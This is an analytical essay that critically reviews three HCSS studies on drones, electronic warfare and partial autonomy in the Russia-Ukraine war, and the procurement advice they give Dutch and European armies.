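# The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies on drones and autonomy in the Russia-Ukraine war

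## What has HCSS studied in this war, and how does it know?

The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) is a Dutch research institute that works on defence, security and international politics. Between October 2025 and June 2026 it published three studies of how cheap drones have changed fighting on land in the war that began with Russia's large-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The scale of drone use is unprecedented. *Design, Destroy, Dominate* (Tourret, 2025), a paper for the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), describes several million drones being built and destroyed each year. HCSS asks what Dutch and other European armies should learn from this, and part of its answer is software that lets a drone finish its task when the enemy has cut its radio link.

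A drone, or uncrewed system, is an air, land or sea vehicle with no one aboard, controlled by a remote operator or its own software. A first-person view (FPV) drone is a small, cheap drone that a pilot steers by watching video from its camera. It is often used only once, as a flying bomb. A loitering munition can wait in the air for a target and destroys itself when it strikes. Military writers call such weapons attritable, meaning cheap enough to lose in large numbers. Electronic warfare means using radio signals to jam, deceive or locate an enemy's equipment, and protecting one's own. Jamming drowns out the signals a drone needs for control or satellite navigation.

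The same weapon can sound very different depending on which term for autonomy describes it. A semi-autonomous weapon performs some steps of an attack itself after a person has chosen or approved the target. Last-mile targeting is semi-autonomous because the software keeps a drone on a target that a person has already chosen, even if the control link fails. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision-support system gathers data and suggests targets or actions to the people who decide, but carries out no attacks itself.

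### The institute and its clients

HCSS says it has around 30 staff and a network of non-resident experts. Much of its work comes from the Dutch state. According to HCSS's *Trending Topic* page, the Ministries of Foreign Affairs and Defence have tasked it and the Clingendael Institute, another Dutch think tank, with research under a framework called PROGRESS, which covers trends in the international order and risks to Dutch national security. HCSS's *Client Overview 2022* (2023) listed both ministries as clients worth more than €500,000. HCSS discloses funding sources above €10,000 once a year, though the newspaper de Volkskrant criticised it in 2023 for a lack of transparency about its finances. The October 2025 and February 2026 studies fall under PROGRESS, and both carry a notice that the authors alone are responsible and that the ministries do not endorse the contents. HCSS wrote the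 June 2026 paper under a separate agreement with the Royal Netherlands Army Command. It also serves as secretariat to GC REAIM, an international commission on military AI whose views are not those of the HCSS authors. The Dutch defence organisation is both a paying client and the main audience for the advice, though this does not discredit the research.

### Three studies, one line of work

*Attritable precision strike*, the October 2025 study, is a short policy brief about what the Dutch army should buy. Stevens (2025) argues for building up a force of loitering munitions and compares three ways to do it by function, range, technological complexity and cost. Friso Stevens is a non-resident senior fellow at HCSS and a scholar at Johns Hopkins University. The brief has no method section. He draws on published material, mostly other institutes' studies and press reports. For the American loitering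 munition he presents as a model, he cites the trade press and the manufacturer.

The February 2026 report, *Lessons from the Jungle for the Zoo*, differs in its evidence because Sweijs, Tenenbaum and Feldhusen (2026) went to Ukraine. They ask how Europe can best support Ukraine and what European armies, industries and societies can learn from it. In the autumn of 2025 they visited Kyiv and met 28 stakeholders, including military operators, defence planners, policymakers, diplomats, people who scout for military technology, and representatives of charities that help to fund the war effort. HCSS (2026) also mentioned technology suppliers when it announced the report on 5 February. The report also draws on desk research.

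The title's jungle is Ukraine's way of producing military technology. Frontline units, factories, volunteers, charities and consultancies work with the central government through formal and informal ties, and most new ideas come from below. The government still matters a great deal in this picture because it certifies systems, allocates budgets and rewards effective brigades. The zoo is Western Europe, where research managers act as keepers, each project sits behind its own fence, and small companies struggle to get in. Its wild animals have grown tame or gone back to where they came from. The image plainly favours the jungle. The competition that speeds up Ukrainian innovation also leaves weak brigades weaker, a problem HCSS discussed at greater length four months later.

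That later paper, *Lessons That Transfer* (June 2026), is the most cautious of the three. It examines which tactical observations from Ukraine would still hold in a future land war involving NATO, and what they imply for European land forces over the next three to five years. Tim Sweijs, the institute's director of research, and Jan Feldhusen wrote it with Markus Iven and Björn de Heer. They picked four observations: constant surveillance of the battlefield, AI that merges intelligence from many sources, the quality of leaders and training, and cheap precision weapons in large numbers. These correspond roughly to the OODA loop, the American colonel John Boyd's model of combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.

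HCSS asks three questions about each observation: whether it is new in land warfare, whether it would apply to a NATO war, and whether it matters for European armies in particular. Surveillance, for example, meets all three criteria. Reconnaissance drones are old, but HCSS considers it new that they are numerous and cheap enough for the smallest units to have their own. It expects the same effect in a NATO war, although aircraft and satellites would do more of the surveillance than they do in Ukraine. It argues that this matters for European armies because they have too few such drones, and compares France's delivery of 1,000 reconnaissance drones over six months with Ukraine's estimated use of 10,000 drones a day. The comparison is loose because it sets peacetime deliveries of one kind of drone against wartime use of every kind.

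### How much weight the evidence can bear

Sweijs and colleagues acknowledge that they did not observe the front directly during their Kyiv visit and had no access to classified operational data. They warn that the people they met, though well informed, saw the war from their own institutional positions, and they describe the result as a synthesis of informed perspectives rather than a comprehensive assessment. Such interviews are useful for learning how a war feels to those who run it. One frontline operator told them that Ukraine needs a kill ratio of one to five to survive, and that his side had lost 15 reconnaissance drones to Russian electronic warfare in one day. His account is probably honest, but it is one person's experience and not enough to establish a typical day's losses.

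The interviews were with Ukrainians, so the February report's information about the Russian side is second-hand. The interviewees also have an obvious stake in Western support. The report's account of Rubicon, an elite Russian drone organisation, relies mainly on CNN and the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group. Many of the numbers also come from other institutes, newspapers or Ukrainian officials, and some were already old when the report came out. For example, the report said in February 2026 that a Ukrainian AI platform "now" detects about 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week, citing a Ukrainian defence ministry announcement from September 2024.

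The June paper adds judgement more than new data. It builds on the February report, and its three-part test rests on argument, not measurement. Sweijs and colleagues discussed the paper in a closed session at HCSS with land warfare experts from the Dutch armed forces. This was a real check, but the experts are anonymous and belong to the same armed forces as the client, and the paper does not record what they disputed. The three studies are also not independent of one another, since Sweijs edited the Stevens brief and is lead author of the other two. Where all three agree, that is best read as one research group's consistent view.

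The June paper cites a second version of the February report. The page numbers in its footnotes match the first version, so HCSS probably did not rearrange the text much, but figures could still have changed.

### The battlefield as HCSS sees it

HCSS says the front has changed from a line into a kill zone, a strip on both sides where the enemy is likely to see and strike anything that moves. Stevens puts its depth at 10 to 15 km. In the February report, Sweijs and colleagues treat that as the minimum and say the zone reaches 30 km in some places. The June paper gives a range of 10 to 30 km. ISW's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* gives a similar estimate of 15 to 25 km from the front line and describes the zone as still expanding. The figures are not strictly comparable, because HCSS does not specify where it starts measuring, but there is little reason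 to doubt the general size.

The zone is so deadly because both armies watch it constantly. They keep small commercial drones in the air in relays, which Sweijs and colleagues call carousels. Each drone flies home after about 15 minutes to change its battery, usually once another has taken its place. Shooting one down gains little time because both sides replace their losses. Tourret estimated that the most common reconnaissance models last about five days on average. Ukraine feeds what its drones and other sensors find into DELTA, battle-management software that combines reports from many sources on one shared map. Ukraine can then assign a target spotted by one unit to whichever weapon is best placed to hit it, whereas Western armies are used to a fixed path from one sensor to one gun.

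As a result, infantry have spread out. At the most forward positions, soldiers hide in covered foxholes in groups of about five, and climbing out to attack or even to go on leave is very risky. Russian assault teams of three or four soldiers slip forward to probe for weak points. Ukrainian units increasingly use ground drones, which cost roughly $20,000 each, to carry supplies forward and bring the wounded back.

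Tanks remain in use, but farther back. Sweijs and colleagues say they work mostly like mobile artillery, firing from a distance at targets their crews often cannot see, then driving off before drones or enemy guns can respond. Under Soviet and Russian doctrine, tanks were meant to break through a defended line and exploit the gap, but this has become too dangerous where drones are densest.

Analysts differ on how transparent the battlefield is. HCSS researchers wrote in February that both sides can hit practically everything along the front, while ISW calls the battlefield only "partially transparent". Sweijs and colleagues take a position between these in the June paper, where they write that movement is effectively impossible in daylight and very risky at night, except in bad weather, when drones fly poorly. This qualified view seems safer, because Russian infiltration teams do get through,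 which would be hard to explain if nothing escaped notice.

### What share of losses do drones cause?

The most quotable numbers in the HCSS studies are two figures for the damage drones do, which are easy to misread as separate estimates that confirm each other. In October 2025 Stevens wrote that FPV drones account for around two-thirds of the Russian armour and weapon systems damaged or destroyed. In February 2026 Sweijs and colleagues wrote that strike drones, mainly FPV drones, account for 60 to 70% of "all combat losses".

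Both citations lead back to the same report by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Stevens cites it directly. Sweijs and colleagues cite Tourret's Ifri paper, and the only source in Tourret's footnote that fits his figure for Ukraine is the RUSI report. That report, *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, draws on fieldwork in November 2024 and January 2025, when Watling and Reynolds visited five Ukrainian brigades and several assault units on the Donetsk and Sumy fronts. They were much closer to the fighting than the HCSS team in Kyiv, but they present their report as a series of field notes, not an academic study, and advise readers to read it alongside other analysis.

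The claim grew broader as others repeated it. Stevens counts Russian equipment, both damaged and destroyed. Tourret gives an estimate for "all losses across all categories" without saying which army suffered them. The February report drops the word "estimated", and readers could easily take "all combat losses" to include dead and wounded soldiers on both sides. A finding from the winter of 2024–25 also became a statement about "now" a year later. Stevens broadens the claim too, since his abstract says drones cause most casualties as well as most equipment losses, while the figure in his text covers only equipment.

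The difference matters because a weapon may account for different shares of the people and the machines lost. A count of losses also misses suppression, which keeps the enemy under cover and can work without destroying anything. Stevens notes that Ukrainian forces still regard artillery as crucial for this.

The broader claim may still be true. According to The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026), a later Ifri report found that drones caused less than 10% of casualties in 2022 and up to 80% in 2025. That estimate covers people and supports the claim, although "up to 80%" is a maximum rather than an average. The HCSS figures are strongest as evidence about Russian equipment around the turn of 2025, when drones did roughly two-thirds of the damage. The Ifri estimate is a better guide to soldiers killed and wounded. The June 2026 paper gives no percentage.

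## Why does jamming push drones toward autonomy, and how far has this gone?

Sweijs and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that the degraded radio spectrum in Ukraine has been "the primary driver for developing AI-enabled drones". They cite no source for that sentence, so the strength of the claim depends on how jamming stops a drone and whether other causes explain the shift equally well.

### How jamming stops a drone

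A remotely flown drone needs a control link, a video link and a way of knowing its position, usually from satellites. Jamming the control link stops the pilot from steering, and jamming the video link cuts off the camera picture. Satellite navigation near the front is now so unreliable that users say "GPS is dead". The crew's transmissions also put it in danger, because an enemy who picks them up from several places can work out where the crew is.

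The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers about this problem. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, describes two kinds of Russian jamming. Large installations disrupt signals over wide areas, while portable jammers protect valuable equipment within a radius of 200 to 300 metres. Stevens puts the radius of a common tactical system at only about 50 metres. With either kind of jamming, a drone often loses its link just before it reaches the target. Ukraine's own jammers also interfere with Ukrainian drones, and hills and buildings can block the signal even without jamming.

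Limited autonomy is useful partly because these portable jammers have a short reach. The pilot can pick a target before the drone enters the jammed area, so software only has to guide the drone over the last few hundred metres, which is much easier than searching for a target unaided.

A frontline operator told HCSS that his side lost 15 reconnaissance drones in one day. They were Mavics, Chinese commercial drones that are meant to fly home after each mission, so they needed radios that better resist jamming or a way to navigate without satellites, rather than software for the final approach to a target. CSIS notes that Ukrainian forces have no direct influence over how the Mavic develops.

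### Four answers to jamming

Both armies have tried to protect the radio link, to replace it with a cable and to build drones that need it less.

| Answer | What it solves | What it costs or leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Jam-resistant radio | Keeps control and video working by changing frequency | The crew still transmits, and the enemy adapts its jammers |
| Fibre-optic cable | Carries control and video with no radio signal to jam | Adds weight, can snag or break, and needs a pilot for each drone |
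| Visual navigation | Gives a position without satellites | Needs a clear view of recognisable ground |
| Last-mile targeting | Completes an attack after the link fails | A person must first find the target, usually over a working link |

Better radios are the least dramatic of these answers to jamming. In *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army's research centre that draws on interviews with 38 Ukrainian and Australian participants, Molloy reports that FPV drones now use a much wider range of frequencies than in 2023. Neither army's jammers along the front can cover the whole range. The advantage is temporary, because the other side can then start jamming each new band.

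Visual navigation compares the drone's camera feed with stored maps or satellite images. Ukraine's long-range attack drones use it to cross a belt of Russian electronic warfare about 60 km wide along the border. The Lyutyi, the drone reportedly behind up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, can navigate by itself, but CSIS found that it still relied mainly on a person for its final approach.

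In last-mile targeting, the pilot locks on to a target in the video image, and the software steers the drone towards that part of the image without having to identify the object. The method is fairly coarse. Operators told CSIS that they expect to hit a tank or trench within a "reasonable" radius, but not necessarily at its weakest point.

### Fibre-optic drones put the claim to the test

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin cable behind it as it flies. The cable carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone, so jamming has no effect and the drone needs no autonomy. If jamming were the only reason for the interest in AI, these drones should have removed much of the need for it.

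Fibre-optic drones spread quickly. According to Molloy, the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhiy Beskrestnov first documented Russian fibre-optic FPV drones on 7 March 2024, and Ukraine matched them a week later. The cable lets pilots fly into basements and tunnels, where a radio-controlled drone would lose its signal. Sweijs and colleagues write that these drones have drastically reduced the value of electronic warfare against drones.

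HCSS's case for autonomy therefore depends on the drawbacks of fibre. Sweijs and colleagues mention limits on range, altitude and manoeuvrability. Stevens adds that cables can break, or tangle when several drones fly together, and that each drone still needs a well-trained pilot. In the woods of Russia's Kursk region, pilots had to fly slowly to avoid snagging the cable, and one of Molloy's interviewees recalled a lot of footage of Ukrainian soldiers shooting these drones down with shotguns.

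The objection about range is weaker than it was. Molloy gives a typical range of 15 to 25 km in January 2026, which already covers much of the kill zone. Later reports put it at 40 to 50 km, and Russia is reportedly extending it to as much as 65 km. But longer cables are heavier, and weight is a good reason to prefer software. Bondar (2026) makes this argument about the Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing attack drone, in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, another CSIS study. The Molniya's guidance software resists jamming in the final approach without reducing range and explosive load as a long cable would.

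The most lasting drawback of cable-guided drones is that each one still needs its own pilot. That has nothing to do with jamming, so it supports the case for autonomy more than it supports HCSS's view that jamming drove the shift. Jamming gave both armies a reason to want drones that could work without a radio link. Weight, range and the supply of pilots then determined whether a drone got a cable or software.

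### Pilots, crews and numbers

HCSS recognises these other motives, though it ranks jamming first. Stevens writes that an effective FPV pilot needs a talent for gaming plus months of training and operational experience. An instructor told CSIS that soldiers can learn the autonomous functions in hours or even minutes. Faster training would appeal to an army short of people even without jamming.

Crews are also in danger. Stevens writes that teams of six to eight must work near the front because their drones have a short range, and that their signals can draw an attack. Molloy calls the drone operator "Target #1". Stevens expects AI-guided drones to remove much of this danger, but that depends on the kind of autonomy. A pilot who uses last-mile targeting over a radio link still transmits until the software has locked on. The crew becomes much harder to find only if the drone flies most of its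 route without contact.

A third attraction is that one operator might control several drones. This was still a distant prospect in March 2025, when CSIS found only small experiments with swarms (groups of drones that coordinate with each other).

CSIS ranks the causes differently from HCSS. It says the Ukrainian military's central aim is to take soldiers out of direct combat, because Russia has far more of them. It lists jamming as one of four problems for drone attacks, along with pilot error, terrain that blocks radio signals and moving targets. Sweijs and colleagues cite the same CSIS study when they explain last-mile targeting. Their claim would be easier to defend if they had called jamming "a" primary driver. Jamming explains well why Ukraine automated navigation and the final approach first, but the shortage of soldiers better explains why it wants to go further.

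### Does autonomy make drones hit more often?

Stevens writes that automated navigation and target recognition make a hit three to four times more likely. He cites the March 2025 study, in which CSIS says autonomous navigation raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. CSIS discusses target recognition separately, so Stevens partly credits it with a gain that CSIS attributes only to navigation.

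The rates come from interviews. CSIS says several people from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on them, but some of those companies sell the technology, and CSIS cites no trial or strike records. It is also unclear whether a drone that hits a vehicle without destroying it counts as a success. CSIS also doesn't say whether the higher rate includes drones that crashed or lost contact before the pilot could lock on, and leaving those out would make the software look better than it is.

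The multiplier depends on the starting success rate and the pilot's skill. Going from 20% to 70–80% is an improvement of three and a half to four times, but from 10% it would be seven to eight times. CSIS reports that highly skilled operators already succeed in 30–50% of missions without this help, so their gain would be between 1.4 and 2.7 times.

The software could plausibly help average pilots a lot, because it takes over at the point where jamming and human error do the most harm. But "three to four times" is an informed estimate from early users and sellers, and the Russians have had time to adapt since. The estimate also applied to a small part of the war, since the 10,000 AI-enhanced drones Ukraine began buying in 2024 equalled about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year.

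### Sea drones and interceptors

Ukraine's sea drones show that a lost connection does not lead straight to autonomy. Sweijs and colleagues trace the drones' design to a 2022 mission that failed near Crimea when the link dropped. The designers added several backup links, including satellite and mobile networks, and software that navigates by recognising terrain. The armed forces were still exploring how to automate the final part of an attack. HCSS credits these drones with destroying about a third of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, but that success may owe more to reliable communications than to AI.

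Interceptor drones, which destroy other drones in the air, are harder to automate because their targets move fast. Their main target is the Shahed, an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. Sweijs and colleagues write that two interceptors, the Ukrainian Bagnet and the American Merops, rely on autonomous target recognition to work under jamming, and that one operator can control several. They report that Merops has destroyed more than 1,000 Shahed-type drones.

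People who fly interceptors describe a more manual job. A member of a Ukrainian brigade that uses 14 types told Molloy that success depends on trained pilots working closely with a radar crew, and that every producer was working towards full autonomy, "but they are not there yet". Ukraine has also been increasing the distance from which pilots can operate interceptors. On 24 March 2026 remotely operated interceptors destroyed Shaheds in the first confirmed case of its kind, and in April the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced plans to expand a system that lets operators work from hundreds or even thousands of kilometres away. This protects crews while keeping the attack under human control. It also gives HCSS's argument some indirect support, since Ukraine seems content to keep a human pilot where the connection holds.

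### Software that finds targets

Sweijs and colleagues also include Avengers, the Ukrainian defence ministry's image-recognition software, in their discussion of autonomy. Avengers is a decision-support system rather than a last-mile targeting system, and it exists mainly because drones produce more video than people can watch.

A volunteer team began the project in 2022 by tracking Russian columns with footage from fixed roadside cameras. When Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine and the fighting settled along a front, the team switched to drone video, where objects are smaller and the angle keeps changing. They found that several small models, each trained on one kind of footage, worked better than a single large one. The software can now prioritize live video with a lot of activity and help analysts spot equipment in poor images. When CSIS studied it, people still did most of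 the classifying and recording of what the video showed.

Those records feed into DELTA, along with radar data, intercepted communications and reports from informants. Volunteers conceived DELTA in 2015 and the armed forces formally adopted it in 2022. It can shorten the time between seeing a target and attacking it even when every weapon is under full manual control.

In August 2025 the defence ministry said that DELTA as a whole was identifying more than 2,000 Russian targets a day, or 14,000 a week. This total includes targets that people found without AI, so it does not show growth from the 12,000 a week the ministry reported for AI detection in 2024. Neither figure shows how many detections were wrong or how often the same vehicle was counted twice.

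Sweijs and colleagues at HCSS say that Kropyva, a mapping and calculation program used by an estimated 90–95% of Ukrainian artillery soldiers, cut artillery targeting time from more than 20 minutes to one. In the next lines they say that DELTA, a separate system, has "compressed kill chains dramatically", but they don't credit it with the cut to one minute. For that figure they cite a 2023 Atlantic Council article about Ukraine's technology sector. Because the figure is several years old and concerns software that automates calculations and coordination, it is poor evidence for what AI has added since.

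### How far had autonomy gone by 2026?

People describing the war often confuse "uncrewed" with "autonomous". In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground vehicles and FPV drones and no infantry. Human operators steered all of them remotely. CSIS concluded a few months later that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield, and that Ukrainian forces kept decisions to attack in human hands. Some companies already wanted to go further, including The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian firm whose five-step plan began with last-mile targeting and ended with drones that take off, attack and land without a pilot.

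Molloy calls the period from mid-2024 to mid-2026 an "industrialised autonomy era". The label fits the spread of software that helps with navigation and guidance, but it fits less well with the interceptor crews' account, in which pilots still do much of the work.

Partial autonomy has become common in Russian drones. Bondar reports that every mass-produced version of the Molniya now comes with basic guidance for the final approach. A person chooses the target, and the software follows a moving shape that stands out from its background. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 Lancets, a more expensive loitering munition. The Lancet is better known for AI. One Russian operator said a software aid "takes over" in the final approach, but Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of a Lancet attack on a sea drone thought a person had probably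 steered it to the end.

The V2U, another Russian attack drone, is the exception. Bondar judges that it is "likely" a fully autonomous weapon that Russia has already used in combat. Ukrainian forces recovered examples in June and July 2025 that contained mobile-network modems. Those from October and November had computers able to recognise objects but no communication equipment, so nobody could have steered them or called off their attacks.

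This is strong evidence that the V2U can attack without human supervision, but weaker evidence that its software chooses the target, because a drone without a link could also fly to a place someone selected before launch. On target selection, Bondar relies on analysis of the recovered software and on the drones' behaviour. In one reported incident in May 2025, seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. But examples recovered over the next two months still had modems, so an operator may have been involved. Bondar also suggests that the drones recognise one another by markings on their wings, but acknowledges that this is an inference.

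Sweijs and colleagues were right to call Ukraine's new drones "semi-autonomous weapons" in February 2026. The term still fits last-mile targeting and the Molniya, but if Bondar is right, it does not fit the V2U. The HCSS report described swarms of autonomous Russian drones as something still to come, when Russia may already have been using an early version for months.

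## What does HCSS advise Dutch and European forces to do?

In October 2025 Stevens advised the Dutch army on which strike drones to acquire and how to get them made. In June 2026 Sweijs and colleagues looked more broadly at what European land forces should change within three to five years. Stevens and Sweijs et al. both call for many more cheap guided weapons in ordinary army units, but they are less clear about how many to stockpile before a war begins.

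### Three ways to arm the Dutch army

Stevens has in mind a long war of attrition in which European armies hold ground against Russia in Finland, the Baltic states or Poland, possibly without American help. He wants the Dutch to fill the air below 3 km with so many armed drones that Russian forces cannot gather for an attack, and he compares three ways to do this.

One proposal is to pair small drones with artillery, as Ukraine has done since 2022. The Dutch army would form three battalions of 600 soldiers to fly FPV drones, which cost from a few hundred to a few thousand euros each. Infantry would carry reconnaissance drones costing at least €2,000, which would also find targets for the guns. Stevens suggests buying 72 self-propelled howitzers at €12 million each, because guns still fire when jamming is heavy or satellites fail. The Netherlands had only 33 such howitzers when he wrote, 22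 of them operational. The new guns alone would cost €864 million, so the plan is much more expensive than the price of the drones suggests.

Another recommendation is to buy longer-range strike drones, which would destroy what an enemy army depends on rather than the army itself. Stevens gives two examples. The Russian Lancet costs about €33,500, flies up to 50 km and is used against artillery, radars and supplies. The Ukrainian Beaver costs about €110,000 and flies up to 1,000 km, far enough to reach Moscow from the Baltic states. He expects such attacks to wear Russia down slowly, not to stop an advance.

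Stevens recommends a third course, AI-guided loitering munitions modelled on the Bolt-M from the American company Anduril, which has a range of 20 km and costs in the "low tens of thousands of dollars". It navigates by itself and can find and track targets, while a person keeps control of the key decisions. He also mentions the HX-2 from the German company Helsing, which costs about €30,000 and has a range of 100 km. It is cheaper than the Lancet and has twice the range, so AI-guided munitions could also do some of the longer-range work.

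### What a hit would cost

Stevens lists prices per drone but does not calculate the munition cost per hit, which is the price of one drone divided by its probability of hitting. Suppose an FPV drone costs €2,000 and hits with probability *p*, while an AI-guided munition costs €20,000 and hits 3.5 times as often. The 3.5 is the midpoint of the "three to four times" that Stevens took from CSIS. The prices are illustrative but fit the ranges he gives.

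- FPV drone: €2,000 / *p*
- AI-guided munition: €20,000 / 3.5*p*, or about €5,700 / *p*

If *p* is 20%, a hit costs €10,000 with the FPV drone and about €28,600 with the AI-guided munition. The AI-guided munition doesn't produce a bigger explosion, since the Bolt-M carries up to 1.35 kg and an FPV drone 1 to 2 kg. The munition's price would have to fall to €7,000 to match the FPV drone's cost per hit. Stevens expects mass orders to lower the price, but he does not say how far.

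The case for the AI-guided munition therefore has to rest on its need for fewer people and its resistance to jamming. If 20% of FPV flights hit their target, a crew needs five flights on average for one hit, compared with fewer than one and a half with the AI-guided munition. Soldiers can also learn to use it faster than an FPV drone. That is a strong argument in the Dutch army's case, because it has trouble recruiting and would need 1,800 people for the three FPV battalions.

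Jamming could reverse the result. If it pushed the FPV drone's hit rate below 7% while the AI-guided munition still hit 70% of the time, the more expensive munition would be cheaper per hit. The gain in crew safety is less certain because the Bolt-M leaves key decisions to a person, who may still need a radio link that an enemy can trace.

The hit rates may come from cheap Ukrainian drones with added guidance software, rather than from weapons like the Bolt-M. If so, the Dutch army could get much of the benefit for far less than €20,000, and any such drone priced under €7,000 would cost less per hit than the manual one. Stevens doesn't consider this fourth option, which looks better than any of his three on cost alone.

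### Factories before stockpiles

Stevens chooses the AI-guided munition but advises against buying it in bulk before a war. A major innovation appears in Ukraine every 8 to 12 weeks, so a drone stored for a year would be four to six innovations behind. He would buy small numbers for testing and training, and instead invest in an industry that can grow quickly. This also postpones the politically sensitive decision to acquire the full force. He argues that such an industry could itself deter Russia by showing that Europe can sustain a long war.

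Under his plan, the state would own factory space and production lines around Eindhoven, modelled on the Scranton Army Ammunition Plant in the United States. Engineers from Dutch research institutes and chip, camera and defence companies would work there alongside drone operators, 3D-printing firms and start-ups. *Everyone is learning the wrong lessons from Ukraine’s drone war* (2026), an article in the trade publication Breaking Defense, lends some support to the general idea by arguing that foreign visitors should study Ukraine's ability to adapt instead of its drones.

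Stevens's argument against stockpiles is weakest for the start of a war. He says Europe can hold out for only weeks or months today, but he gives no figure for how long factories would need to reach full output or how many munitions the army should have on the first day. He also writes that most adaptations in Ukraine happen through software updates, which undercuts his objection because an army can update stored drones too. A sensible compromise would be to store enough easily updated munitions for the first weeks and rely on factories for the rest.

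Manufacturers in peacetime also have no front line to learn from. Stevens acknowledges this and proposes studying wars abroad. In their February report, Sweijs and colleagues suggest the more direct route of working with Ukrainian companies. Under the "Danish model", European governments pay Ukrainian manufacturers to produce weapons for Ukraine's own forces. Labour is cheaper in Ukraine and production cycles are often much shorter, but Russia can strike the factories and the money does little for European industry. The February report therefore favours joint ventures, in which European and Ukrainian firms work together on contracts that European governments fund. Britain already hosts production of a Ukrainian-designed sea drone. Trust is a problem, since European firms worry about leaks of their technology and Ukrainian firms about losing control of their data and algorithms.

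### Which lessons would hold in a NATO war?

Sweijs and colleagues asked whether their four observations from Ukraine were new, would apply in a NATO war and were relevant to Europe, and reached the following conclusions.

| Observation | Is it new? | Would it transfer? | Why does it matter in Europe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant surveillance | The sensors are old, but their number, low price and spread to small units are new | Yes, with more help from aircraft and satellites | Armies have too few drones and too little electronic warfare equipment |
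| AI-enabled intelligence fusion | Military software is old, but the scale and speed are new | Yes | Europe has no equivalent of DELTA |
| The human factor | No, though Ukraine's system of competition arguably is | Partly | Every brigade in a small force must perform well |
| Mass precision | Guided weapons are old, but cheap ones in the hands of small units are new | Yes | Armies lack both the weapons and defences against them |

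Most of the practical advice follows from the first and last rows. Brigades and smaller units should have their own reconnaissance drones, interceptors and electronic warfare equipment, and every combat formation should have loitering munitions. Troops should use decoys and false radio signals, and control their transmissions so the enemy cannot locate them. Depots, repair shops, medical posts and headquarters behind the front should be able to spread out and move. Large attacks remain possible only where an army has first temporarily blinded the enemy's sensors.

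The transfer test is easier to pass than it looks. Sweijs and colleagues argue mainly that software and cheap weapons do not depend on conditions specific to Ukraine and that Russia will have them. This shows that NATO would face them in a war, but not that they would dominate the fighting as they do in Ukraine, where neither side controls the air and the front moves slowly.

Their most vivid evidence of NATO's weakness comes from Exercise Hedgehog 2025 in Estonia. They write that Ukrainian drone specialists "eliminated two battalions in a single day" in simulated combat, and that the exercise exposed dense columns of vehicles, poor concealment and an inability to disperse. Their source is *The Menace of Misunderstanding* (Oliviero and Halton, 2026), a commentary published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, not an official report on the exercise. They don't give the number of drones,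 the battalions' defences or the rules for counting losses. The result is a good reason to train against drones, but not a basis for predicting how many vehicles NATO would lose in a real battle.

### Maven and the case for European software

NATO announced in April 2025 that it had acquired Maven, an AI-enabled system that merges intelligence and helps find targets. Sweijs and colleagues accept that Maven fills a gap, but they object to depending on one American supplier, Palantir. They compare this dependence with Ukraine's reliance on Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. SpaceX restricted Ukraine's use of Starlink for attacks, and in February 2026 its owner, Elon Musk, cut off access for Russian forces.

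The comparison is apt because in both cases one company's decision changed what an army could do. Sweijs and colleagues recommend a European system that would start as a fallback and eventually replace Maven, even though Europe would pay for both systems in the meantime. They also want computing power and data spread across many sites so that the software keeps working during cyberattacks and jamming.

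Europe would not get its own DELTA just by replacing Maven, which NATO is putting into its strategic and operational headquarters. Ukrainian brigades also use DELTA, so a European replacement would have to serve much lower levels of command to help the units that Sweijs and colleagues worry about most. They also overstate the evidence for what AI adds, since the June paper credits AI-enabled fusion with the faster artillery targeting that their February report credited to Kropyva. The fear of dependence would still be reasonable if AI sped up targeting much less.

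### Points for strikes

Ukraine rewards drone crews through its Army of Drones Bonus programme. As Sweijs and colleagues described it in February, a crew uploads video of a strike to DELTA, and a verification team checks it with the help of AI. The unit then receives points, perhaps 10 for a Russian tank and 40 for an FPV pilot, which it can spend on equipment in an online military marketplace. Successful units quickly get more of the equipment that works, and the footage helps train target-recognition software.

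The points scheme also gives strong brigades a further advantage. Ukrainian brigades already compete for recruits, and a brigade that does well earns better equipment on top of better soldiers. The 3rd Assault Brigade receives more than 500 volunteer applications a month, while more than 1,700 soldiers deserted from the 155th Mechanized Brigade. Poor leadership and training explain much of that difference, and Sweijs and colleagues don't measure the scheme's separate effect. They do mention doubts about whether a count of destroyed targets reflects their military value. For example, a crew that keeps a road closed for a week may earn very few points.

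In June, HCSS recommended that European armies experiment with "gamification", the awarding of points for strikes, while keeping recruitment and standards under central control. That caution is wise because Ukraine, with more than 130 brigades, can tolerate some weak ones, and a small European army can't. But a peacetime army has no strikes to reward, so it would have to award points in exercises, where soldiers may learn to please the umpires. HCSS's advice to give lower-level units money and legal room to try things, and to get their findings to engineers quickly, is simpler and more useful.

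### What does it cost to shoot down a drone?

HCSS has good reason to say that Europe cannot rely on expensive missiles against cheap drones. Sweijs and colleagues put the price of one modern Patriot interceptor at $4 million or more. Russia launched 728 drones on a single day in July 2025. Firing one Patriot missile at each would have cost about $2.9 billion, while the same number of Merops interceptor drones, at $15,000 each, would have cost about $11 million.

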